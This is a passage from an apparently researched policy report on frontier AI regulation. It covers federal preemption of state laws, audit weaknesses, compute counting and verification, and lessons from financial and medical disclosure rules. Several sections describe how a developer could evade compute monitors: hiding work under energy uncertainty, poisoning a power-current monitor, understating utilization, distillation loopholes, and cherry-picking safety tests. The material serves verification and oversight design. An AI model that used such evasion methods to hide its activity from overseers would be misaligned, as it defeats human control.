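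So far the differences between those three laws are small. A developer that reported every incident within New York's 72 hours would also meet California's usual 15-day deadline, and could probably use one safety framework for all three states. The ASSURE Act makes the argument for a national rule much stronger, because California could suspend training of a model that the whole country uses, and another state might later order the developer to do something incompatible.

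Supporters of state laws reply that Congress might override them and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal those laws. The Supreme Court also made one likely challenge harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from confined pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

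According to Representative Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's override would still let states enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set conditions for the AI they buy. California could therefore probably refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed a safety review, but could not require every developer to pass one.

The exchange would make some protections stronger and others weaker. Unlike California law, the U.S. House bill would require companies to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and would let fines accumulate daily. But its ban on false statements would be narrower than California's, covering only statements in transparency reports that the company knew were inaccurate. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations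 would put theirs on hold.

Khan warns that if Congress overrides state law before federal standards and tests exist, neither system will work in the meantime. This could happen under the FRONTIER Act, because its framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment and its adequacy assessments have no firm starting date. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until companies have to comply with its federal replacement. It could also make the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, though that would give up the uniformity developers want.

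The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the discussion draft that preceded the federal FRONTIER Act. The industry groups' opposition counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which the industry as a whole writes a law for itself, but a few of the largest developers could still benefit.

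### The case that these measures are too weak

Some critics want governments to stop or license the development of the most powerful AI, and think inspecting it will make it look acceptable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, and they call for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. If these critics are right, an audit could confirm that a company followed every step of its plan without giving the public any reason to feel reassured.

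Some employees share part of this worry. VandeHei and Allen report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

A favorable audit could increase the danger by leading hospitals to buy a product they would otherwise have avoided, investors to fund a larger model, or lawmakers to decide that they had dealt with the problem. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) argues that audits can entrench the power of technology companies and distract from stronger measures. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use the term "audit washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) for weak audits that make a harmful system look responsible.

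People could easily mistake a compliance audit of an AI developer's framework for a check of its models. The same kind of mistake was possible with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The company filled them with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly approved its quality system. It knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants by the time French officials stopped sales in 2010. TÜV Rheinland's job was to review procedures and documents, but patients and surgeons could easily have taken its approval to mean that someone had checked the implants.

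AI auditors also lack agreed tests. Khan finds none for loss of control, and points out that an audit against a company's own framework doesn't check whether its public reports are complete. Supporters of audits can reply that licensing has the same problem, since officials also need tests to decide whether to grant a license.

When tests are inconclusive, a licensing law that puts the burden of proof on the developer would make the company wait, while the audit laws usually let it go ahead. OpenAI's proposal is similar to the audit laws. It would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluation ran past the deadline. With the science this uncertain, whether a company has to wait may matter more than the details of the audit.

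Current penalties are also small. California's maximum fine equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first half of 2026. A year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost $365 million, or about four days of revenue. Courts could also order a company to comply, which may worry it more than a fine. But these fines alone would not stop a company that expected to earn billions from an early release.

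Despite these objections, audits can still be useful to someone who wants stricter limits. A government that capped training runs would need to count chips, inspect records and catch cheating, and the higher assurance levels exist to develop those methods. Yoshua Bengio contributed to the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues and also signed the statement calling for a ban. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI now propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Enforcing those limits would require some way to check the companies' proof.

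Weak laws have not prevented stronger ones so far. California required publication in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and California legislators are now considering evaluators with a route to emergency orders. Serious incidents may have driven much of this, and a period without them could still make lawmakers complacent. Lawmakers can reduce false comfort by requiring auditors to state prominently what they did not examine. An Illinois auditor, for example, should state on the first page that it checked the company's compliance and did not judge whether its models were safe.

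## Whether compute and spending can be counted and checked

A law that applies above 10^26 operations and an audit that looks for hidden training runs both work only if somebody can count operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on the compute figures that companies report and have no independent technical way to check them.

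### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. It performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many models use only part of their network for each token, and for these models only the active parameters count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). The run takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count later training, so if that adds 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

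A 10% addition is realistic, since Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put later training at 10% to 20% of a model's compute and that many expected the share to grow. The rule of thumb also fits this stage poorly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from their scores, so the count has to include the text it generates as well as the text it learns from.

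Even simple pretraining has more than one defensible compute total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add about two operations per parameter for each token. In the example, the chips would then perform about 1.28 × 10^26 operations before any later training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines leave out this repeated work. A developer could therefore be above or below the threshold depending on whether it counts only the operations that are mathematically required or all the operations the chips performed.

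An auditor can also start from the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to each customer:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, often about 40% in large training runs. The two methods should roughly agree, so a large gap between their results would be a good reason to question the developer's figures.

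### What belongs in the count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on a project, even on work that contributed nothing to the final model.
2. Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources that other people made.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when a developer can't get exact figures.
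5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with a reason for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

The FRONTIER Act has thresholds for both compute and spending, and they treat the hard cases differently.

| Hard case | Casper and colleagues | FRONTIER Act, compute | FRONTIER Act, spending |
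|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned training runs | Count | Unclear | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Count | Not mentioned | Probably count |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | Count toward the smaller model | Probably don't count toward the smaller model | Count |
| Paid queries to another company's model | Count, using an estimate | Not mentioned | Probably count |
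| Another developer's free, open model | Leave out | Unclear | Nothing to count |
| Safety training and safety tests | Leave out if they do nothing else | Training counts | Count |

Whether failed runs count can easily decide the result. If the developer in the example had abandoned an earlier attempt after 3 × 10^25 operations, Casper and colleagues would put the project's total at 1.26 × 10^26. The bill counts the "original training run" and later modifications, and a company could argue that an abandoned attempt is neither.

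Synthetic data adds less to the total unless there is a lot of it. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion active parameters would need 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is still enough to push the example over 10^26.

The biggest loophole is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported spending less than $6 million to train its V3 model but left out the cost of R1, whose outputs helped train it. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model that it never releases, and 2 × 10^25 to train a student model that is nearly as capable. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer. But if only the student's own training counts, the company could sell the student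 without the transparency report that California requires for a frontier model.

Counting all of the teacher model's training compute toward the smaller model's total would close this loophole, but it would also put every small model trained from the same teacher over the threshold. Casper and colleagues don't settle how to treat families of similar models, but they suggest that lawmakers may prefer to regulate the family or the developer.

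Under the proposed rule on open models, a retailer that customizes a downloaded model would count only its own work, which is sensible. If a developer builds on a model it released recently, for example in the previous six months, the earlier work would count too. Otherwise the developer could publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero. The compute used to answer paid queries to a private model also counts, and the developer can estimate it from the price.

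The exemption for safety work is harder to defend. Casper and colleagues want it so that a threshold doesn't discourage safety training, and they would make companies justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check. But companies and auditors would argue about the large part of later training that makes a model both safer and more useful. The exemption would change the result only for a developer already close to the threshold, so it hardly seems worth the trouble.

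### Thresholds on company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by basing the threshold on a company's spending. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

Some critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding because it used more computing power on each answer. The definition of training could also become unworkable. If models keep learning while customers use them, a legislature must decide whether all of that use counts as training. If a large model discovers a better design and the developer uses it to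 train a smaller one, a legislature must decide whether the smaller model has the same legal status as the larger one. Different states could decide these questions differently.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts all "AI-related development expenditures", which are amounts attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. It counts them regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts or on its tax return. Ball's draft statute instead counts expenditures recognized under American accounting standards and "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, including staff, contractors and data but not general overhead. Casper and colleagues exclude staff costs and hardware purchases from their cost count.

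These differences matter most for chips. Suppose a developer buys $3 billion of chips, expects them to last six years, and uses them 45% of the time for research and the rest for customers. Under the House bill, $1.35 billion could count as soon as the company pays. Under Ball's draft, perhaps nothing would count, because research is not the main use. If research took 55% of the time, the purchase would probably count under Ball's draft, but perhaps only as $500 million a year as the chips lost value. Spending therefore has counting problems too, though companies already keep these records and financial auditors check them.

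A company might try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such structures, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies. The House bill adds up spending across affiliates, but its wording could still leave a gap, because it defines affiliates only as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a direct parent. Ball's draft covers both direct and indirect control, starting at 25% of the votes.

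Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that a spending threshold misses cheap but dangerous models. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the largest developers would need rules of their own.

Separate thresholds for compute and spending would help, since a company can substitute one for the other. Data written by people costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while data written by models uses a lot of compute but costs little money. Principle 6 would cover a company that crossed either threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act's audit duties apply only to a company that crosses both of them and a revenue threshold.

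Spending seems the better basis for deciding which companies have duties, but it is nearly useless for detecting a hidden training run. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, but a company that already owns the chips would pay little extra apart from electricity.

### One run among billions of chip-hours

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization. A company with 500,000 such chips has about 4.4 billion chip-hours a year. The run would use 1.6% of them, so a 2% error in the company's accounts could hide it. The largest developers may have far more capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, the $50 billion of computing that OpenAI has committed to for 2026 would buy 25 billion chip-hours, and the run would use less than 0.3% of them.

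To show that it had not carried out a forbidden run, a company would have to account for nearly everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this kind of accounting, in which the company shows that none of its recorded jobs belonged to a forbidden run and that together the jobs used the full capacity of its data centers.

An auditor needs more precision to detect a smaller run. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 16% of the capacity of 500,000 chips, which would be hard to hide in rounding errors. Compute accounting is therefore much more promising for a limit near the size of the largest runs than for the 10^26 threshold in current laws.

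### Bills and power records

Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips and for how long, because they charge for it. Ansari rates these records as ready to use now. They show chip-hours quite accurately, but an auditor would have to estimate the number of operations. If the auditor assumed 40% utilization and the customer achieved 50%, the estimate would be a fifth too low. A customer can divide its work among several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers should share information. Even shared records would not cover chips that the developer owns.

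Power meters do cover those chips, and an outsider could install and guard one without trusting the developer's software. Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit the total number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this limit on an Nvidia A100 chip and found it very loose.

The trouble is that the energy cost of an operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on how precisely the chip stored its numbers. Even in a single 16-bit format, some data cost twice as much to process as other data. A cheater can run the declared work on cheap data, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. In simplified form, the limit is:

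hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of the declared work + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ energy cost of a hidden operation

If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, uncertainty about how much energy that work uses could hide other work equal to 90% of the chip's full capacity. Uncertainty about idle power could hide another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast, which also lets it fit into the remaining 58% of the time. When Kimpson and colleagues built such an attack, it hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have.

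An inspector who knows more can tighten the limit. Each row in the table assumes everything in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows | Hidden work that the energy total can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work would resemble two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
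| The chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The second row also requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, which there is no ready way to measure independently. Even the last figure would be far too loose for the company with 500,000 chips, which could hide about nine runs of 10^26 operations in a year if that figure applied to all of them. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from a few chips of an older model, but better equipment would have to improve the result enormously.

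The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle of calculating and pausing to exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. When the operator disguised training by drastically varying the work in each cycle, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

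That test used only simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. The method would suit a data center that is supposed to serve only customers. It would help much less at a site where a developer openly trains models all year, because the inspector would need to know which run caused the rhythm.

A sensor on each chip can help check whether it is running only declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test on one Nvidia H200. A probe clamped to its power supply recorded the current while the chip ran only declared work, and a monitor then flagged anything different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

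At that rate, probes on 500,000 chips would produce about 57,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to monitor a small sample or make the alarm less sensitive. The operator can also corrupt the monitor by secretly training a model while the inspector records examples of honest use. The monitor then learns to accept training and gives no sign that anything is wrong. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest ones completely hid one kind of disguised training run.

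### Sampling the logs

An auditor can check a random sample of chip-hours instead of all of them. If a hidden run took 1.6% of the chip-hours, a random sample of 290 would include at least one from the run 99% of the time. The auditor has to sample from all chips and times, rather than from the company's list of jobs, because the company could leave a job off the list.

Recognizing a false log is harder than including one in a sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust. If rerunning a job exposed a false log only 30% of the time, the auditor would need about 970 samples for the same confidence, which still seems manageable. Some checks would take a lot of computing, though, because a sampled hour on one chip may belong to a job that used thousands of chips.

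Training is hard to repeat exactly because fast training software can round numbers slightly differently each time. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the direction in which each training step changed the model and allows for small, normal differences.

Even if a job is repeated and found to be genuine, a company can use it to hide other computing by understating how efficiently its chips run. Suppose a company reports 40% utilization when its chips achieve 41%. All its declared work would then finish in 2.4% less time than the logs state, which frees more than enough chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations. To catch this, an auditor would have to measure utilization to within about one percentage point, on software that the company's engineers constantly improve.

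Random sampling is probably the best method available today. It would catch a careless company, or one that hid a very large run with crude false records. A company that hid a smaller run with convincing false logs would have a good chance of escaping detection.

### Proving how a model was trained

Logs would be more trustworthy if a company couldn't rewrite them afterwards. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that produces a certificate while a model trains:

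1. The developer commits to a starting model and a training program.
2. At each update, the software makes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and of the data it used.
3. It adds these to a signed chain in which every entry depends on the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain.
4. It repeats randomly chosen updates and checks that each gives the recorded result.
5. An outsider checks the chain and confirms that the finished model matches one of its fingerprints.

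The random checks work well against extensive cheating. If the software repeated 1% of updates, a developer that forged 500 of them would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, though one that forged a single update would have a 99% chance. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints to reveal small, targeted changes to the weights as well.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training with it took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The model in the opening example has 200 times as many active parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't alter disguised software running on its own machines. That may be reasonable for academic papers, which they had in mind, but a frontier developer that wanted to hide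 a training run would have much more skill and motive to attack the software.

Zero-knowledge proofs would need less trust, but a system that Liu and Sharma cite takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a compromise for fine-tuning. The provider records the model's state between blocks of layers, and the customer can choose any block to rerun inside sealed hardware, so a check doesn't have to repeat the whole step.

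Certificates showing that a stated training run produced a particular model would settle many counting disputes. An auditor could read the model's size and the amount of data from the certificate, then calculate the number of operations, including those in later training. But the certificates would not reveal other runs, so a company could have a valid certificate for every model it sells while training another in secret.

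### Records that chips sign

The chips could supply the missing records. Some Nvidia chips can already sign a statement identifying the software they started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign a certificate for every job, and that their startup software prevent any certificate from being skipped or deleted. An auditor could then add up the certificates and compare the total with the number of chips. No one has shown such a complete record working across a frontier developer's data centers.

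The hardware is improving. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) then trained models in that mode on one machine with eight newer chips, and training slowed by 10% to 13%. They work for a company that sells this kind of computing, and they did not test its security or train across several machines.

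For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing for training, a 10% slowdown would cost $1 billion, or 200 times a $5 million audit fee. The developer would have a much stronger case for objecting to the slowdown than to the fee.

The larger doubt is whether these features are secure enough. Companies sell them to protect customers from whoever runs the data center. In an AI audit, they would have to withstand the owner of the chips, who can open them and has years to experiment. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors. Ansari thinks commercial signing features still fall well short of what an inspector would need against a government with physical access, and recommends designs that reveal tampering, since preventing all of it is unrealistic.

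Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers built them for debugging, and a company could interfere with them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to rely on.

Measurements at a declared data center would not reveal chips that the company kept elsewhere. A secret site with 8,000 of the chips in the example could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a year. An inspector would be more likely to learn of such a site from the supplier's sales records, the local electricity company or an employee.

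## Whether mandatory disclosure changes conduct: evidence from finance and medical research

Disclosing accurate compute figures and safety plans protects people only if someone reads them and companies then behave differently. The United States has required disclosure from companies that sell shares since the 1930s and from medical researchers since around 2000, so there has been time to study whether people read disclosures and whether conduct changes.

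### The dispute over the securities laws

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to publish audited accounts and a description of their business before selling new shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required companies listed on stock exchanges to report regularly. For the next thirty years, few people tested whether these laws had helped investors.

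George Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) tested whether the US securities laws of the 1930s had helped investors. He compared new industrial shares issued in the 1920s with those issued between 1949 and 1955, measuring each group's performance against the market over the following five years. Investors did about equally badly in both periods. Returns varied less after the laws, which Stigler attributed to riskier companies no longer being able to sell shares. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that his data contained errors and, once corrected, favored the later period.

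George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales before 1934, about 62% of those he studied, with the rest, which the new law forced to start. If the sales figures had been news to investors, the second group's shares should have behaved differently around the change, but Benston found no difference that he could attribute to the law. However, the exchange already made these companies publish accounts, so they had relatively little left to reveal.

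Carol Simon (1989) found that investors overpaid before 1933, but not after, for new shares in unproven companies that traded outside the New York Stock Exchange. Investors had known less about these companies than about those on the exchange, where new shares were priced about right throughout.

Better evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting rules to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange). Listed companies already followed the rules, so researchers could use them for comparison. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares in the most affected companies rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between when the law was first proposed and when it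 took effect, those companies outperformed by 11.5% to 22.1%, though other events over such a long period could explain part of that.

Greenstone and colleagues suggest that managers who had to report focused more on shareholders' interests, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders. Under both explanations, managers treated the readers of the reports better. An AI developer that responded in the same way would look after its investors, who are not the people most exposed to a catastrophe.

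A study of mining is more relevant to AI because it measured safety. A 2010 law required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. They think the most likely reason is that more people became aware of the records. Having to report injury figures to shareholders every quarter gives managers a reason to ask about them.

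### What companies filed under the cyberattack rule

Some proposals for AI items in securities filings copy the cyberattack disclosure rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023 (SEC, 2023). Strauss and colleagues write that the rule "seems to have worked", because companies disclose attacks sooner and in a more comparable form, and appear to devote more resources to the problem.

*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, found that companies now disclose cyberattacks far sooner after discovering them. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that half of the companies that filed under the new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K in its first year did so within 4.5 business days of detecting the attack. CyberScoop reported that a law firm counted 60% more incident disclosures since the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, although an increase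 in attacks could account for some of those.

The filings contain much less detail than investors might have hoped. Of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count, only nine ever identified a material impact. According to the thesis, the first notices after the rule were shorter and less specific than earlier ones, though companies were more likely to follow them up. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) describes companies as quick to report but unwilling to give more than the minimum detail.

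Part of the problem is that the four-day deadline starts only when the company itself decides that an attack is material. In July 2024 AT&T reported that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers. It filed under Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to have a material effect on its finances. SEC staff asked why it had used that item. Most of those customers would probably have considered the theft important regardless of its effect on AT&T's finances.

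In May 2024, the SEC told companies to use the voluntary catch-all Item 8.01, rather than the mandatory Item 1.05, for cyberattacks they had not found to be material. Before that statement, 17 companies had used Item 1.05 and six had used Item 8.01. By the end of the year, another nine had used Item 1.05 and 28 had used Item 8.01, so the mandatory item's share fell from about three-quarters of filers to a quarter. This made Item 1.05 filings more meaningful, but anyone who counted only those would now miss most of the reported attacks. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to find 309 notices of cyber incidents filed since 2022, of which only 48 were under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, companies reported about two-thirds of the incidents under other items.

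Nobody outside the companies knows how many serious attacks went unreported, and even the number of reports is in doubt. A tracker described by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) listed 29 companies that had reported under the mandatory item by May 2026, but six months earlier *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) had already counted 36. Both counts are small for a stock market with thousands of companies.

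Investors do react to some of these notices. Block looked at 54 filings and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. These figures are rough because Block didn't adjust for market-wide movements and treated each company's repeat filings as separate incidents, though some were probably updates. But if large companies, which include every leading AI developer, really lose nothing, the stock market gives them little reason to improve their security.

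The annual cybersecurity section that the rule requires is closer to an AI developer's safety framework. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, studied 3,440 of these sections from 2024 and found that investors and analysts hardly responded. The quality of a company's disclosure depended on its size, its auditor, what its peers wrote and several other factors, but not on whether it had suffered a cyberattack. One explanation is that companies keep their descriptions vague to avoid helping hackers, and AI developers would have the same excuse. Inside companies, however, the rule increased documentation and made cyber risks more visible to senior managers, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. As with the mines, the disclosures may have mainly influenced the executives who had to approve them.

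None of these studies measured whether companies became harder to hack. It is also doubtful that strong enforcement deserves the credit Strauss and colleagues give it. The SEC did punish misleading statements about earlier attacks. Flagstar, a bank, received a $3.5 million penalty for saying it had no evidence that attackers had accessed customers' data, when it had learned a day earlier that they had taken it. But according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, as of May 2026 the SEC had brought no case over a late or inadequate filing under the new item.

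The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule may not last. In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked for comments on changing the disclosures. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) describes the reply from five trade associations, which asked the SEC in SIFMA's *Reforming Regulation S-K's Cybersecurity Disclosures (Joint Trades)* to repeal the requirements for both incident reports and the annual cybersecurity section. Roland's *US SEC should cancel 2023 cyber disclosure rules, banking group says* (2026) reports that by June a banking group was citing frontier AI models as a further reason for repeal, because they expose companies to new threats.

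Atkins also objects to using disclosure to change conduct. When the SEC proposed dropping its climate rule in May 2026, he said that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", according to E&E News' *SEC proposal pulls the plug on climate disclosures*. Most supporters of AI disclosure want it mainly to make companies behave more safely, so they can't expect much help from this SEC.

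### Registering medical trials in advance

Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures twenty unrelated outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one outcome will show a "significant" effect by luck, and the researchers could present that outcome as the one they had meant to study. Registration makes this harder because researchers must name the main outcome before they have the results.

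Congress ordered a public registry of clinical trials in 1997, and it opened as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Many sponsors ignored it until a group of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Because researchers need to publish, the journals' policy increased registration faster than the law had. Between May and October 2005, as the journals' deadline passed, the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

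Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether registration changed what researchers reported in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had registered in advance, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had registered in advance, two (8%) did.

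Other explanations don't fit the evidence well. The newer trials compared treatments with a placebo about as often as the older ones, so they didn't set a harder comparison. Nearly all the large trials were published, so journals' preference for positive results can't explain much of the difference. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, up to about half of these trials might have reported success, a share similar to that of the older group.

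Kaplan and Irvin's tables show that the drop remains among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or another clinical event. About seven of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards. The drop therefore does not seem to be due only to the older trials' tendency to measure easier things, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery.

Even so, the study can't establish that registration was the cause, and its authors say so. All the registered trials came later, when ordinary heart care was better and the institute was more closely involved in running trials. If the obvious treatments had already succeeded in the 1980s, later trials would have failed more often even without a registry.

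Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favorable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered trials (64%) in specialty journals. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such gap among trials of new cancer drugs.

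Registration also has an obvious weakness because researchers can change the entry or ignore it. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a significant proportion of trials changed their main outcome after the study had begun. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the researchers' plans and found 58 with errors serious enough to need a correction. They sent the journals a letter about each one, and the journals published 23. Journals like these had forced researchers to register their trials, but were much less interested in checking what the researchers then did.

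An AI developer has a similar freedom to choose its tests. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each of ten versions of a test has an independent 30% chance of making it look safe. A company that ran all ten would get at least one reassuring result 97% of the time, and could put only that one in its transparency report. A safety framework that named the exact test and danger threshold beforehand would prevent this. But California lets a company change its framework before publishing the change, so the company can rewrite the framework after seeing its test results, like a researcher who rewrites a trial registration after seeing the data.

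### Late results and missing fines

A 2007 law went further and required sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry, usually within a year of completing data collection for the main outcome. The maximum fine was $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Only 41% had posted results on time, and 64% had posted them at all by the time of the study. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few.

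The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the requirement for most of these trials, sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and fined no one. The FDA said most sponsors complied after a preliminary letter, which suggests more of this modest enforcement would have worked.

A sponsor that was a year late could in theory have owed $3.65 million, several times the maximum fine under California's SB 53, but the prospect of such fines had little effect because nobody imposed them.

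### Payments to doctors

American drug and device companies must report nearly everything of value that they give to doctors, down to small meals. The government has published these payments by name in a searchable database, Open Payments, since 2014, but patients rarely use it. In a national survey, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) matched about 3,500 adults to their doctors' payments. In the previous year, 65% had seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 12% knew that the information was public and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments.

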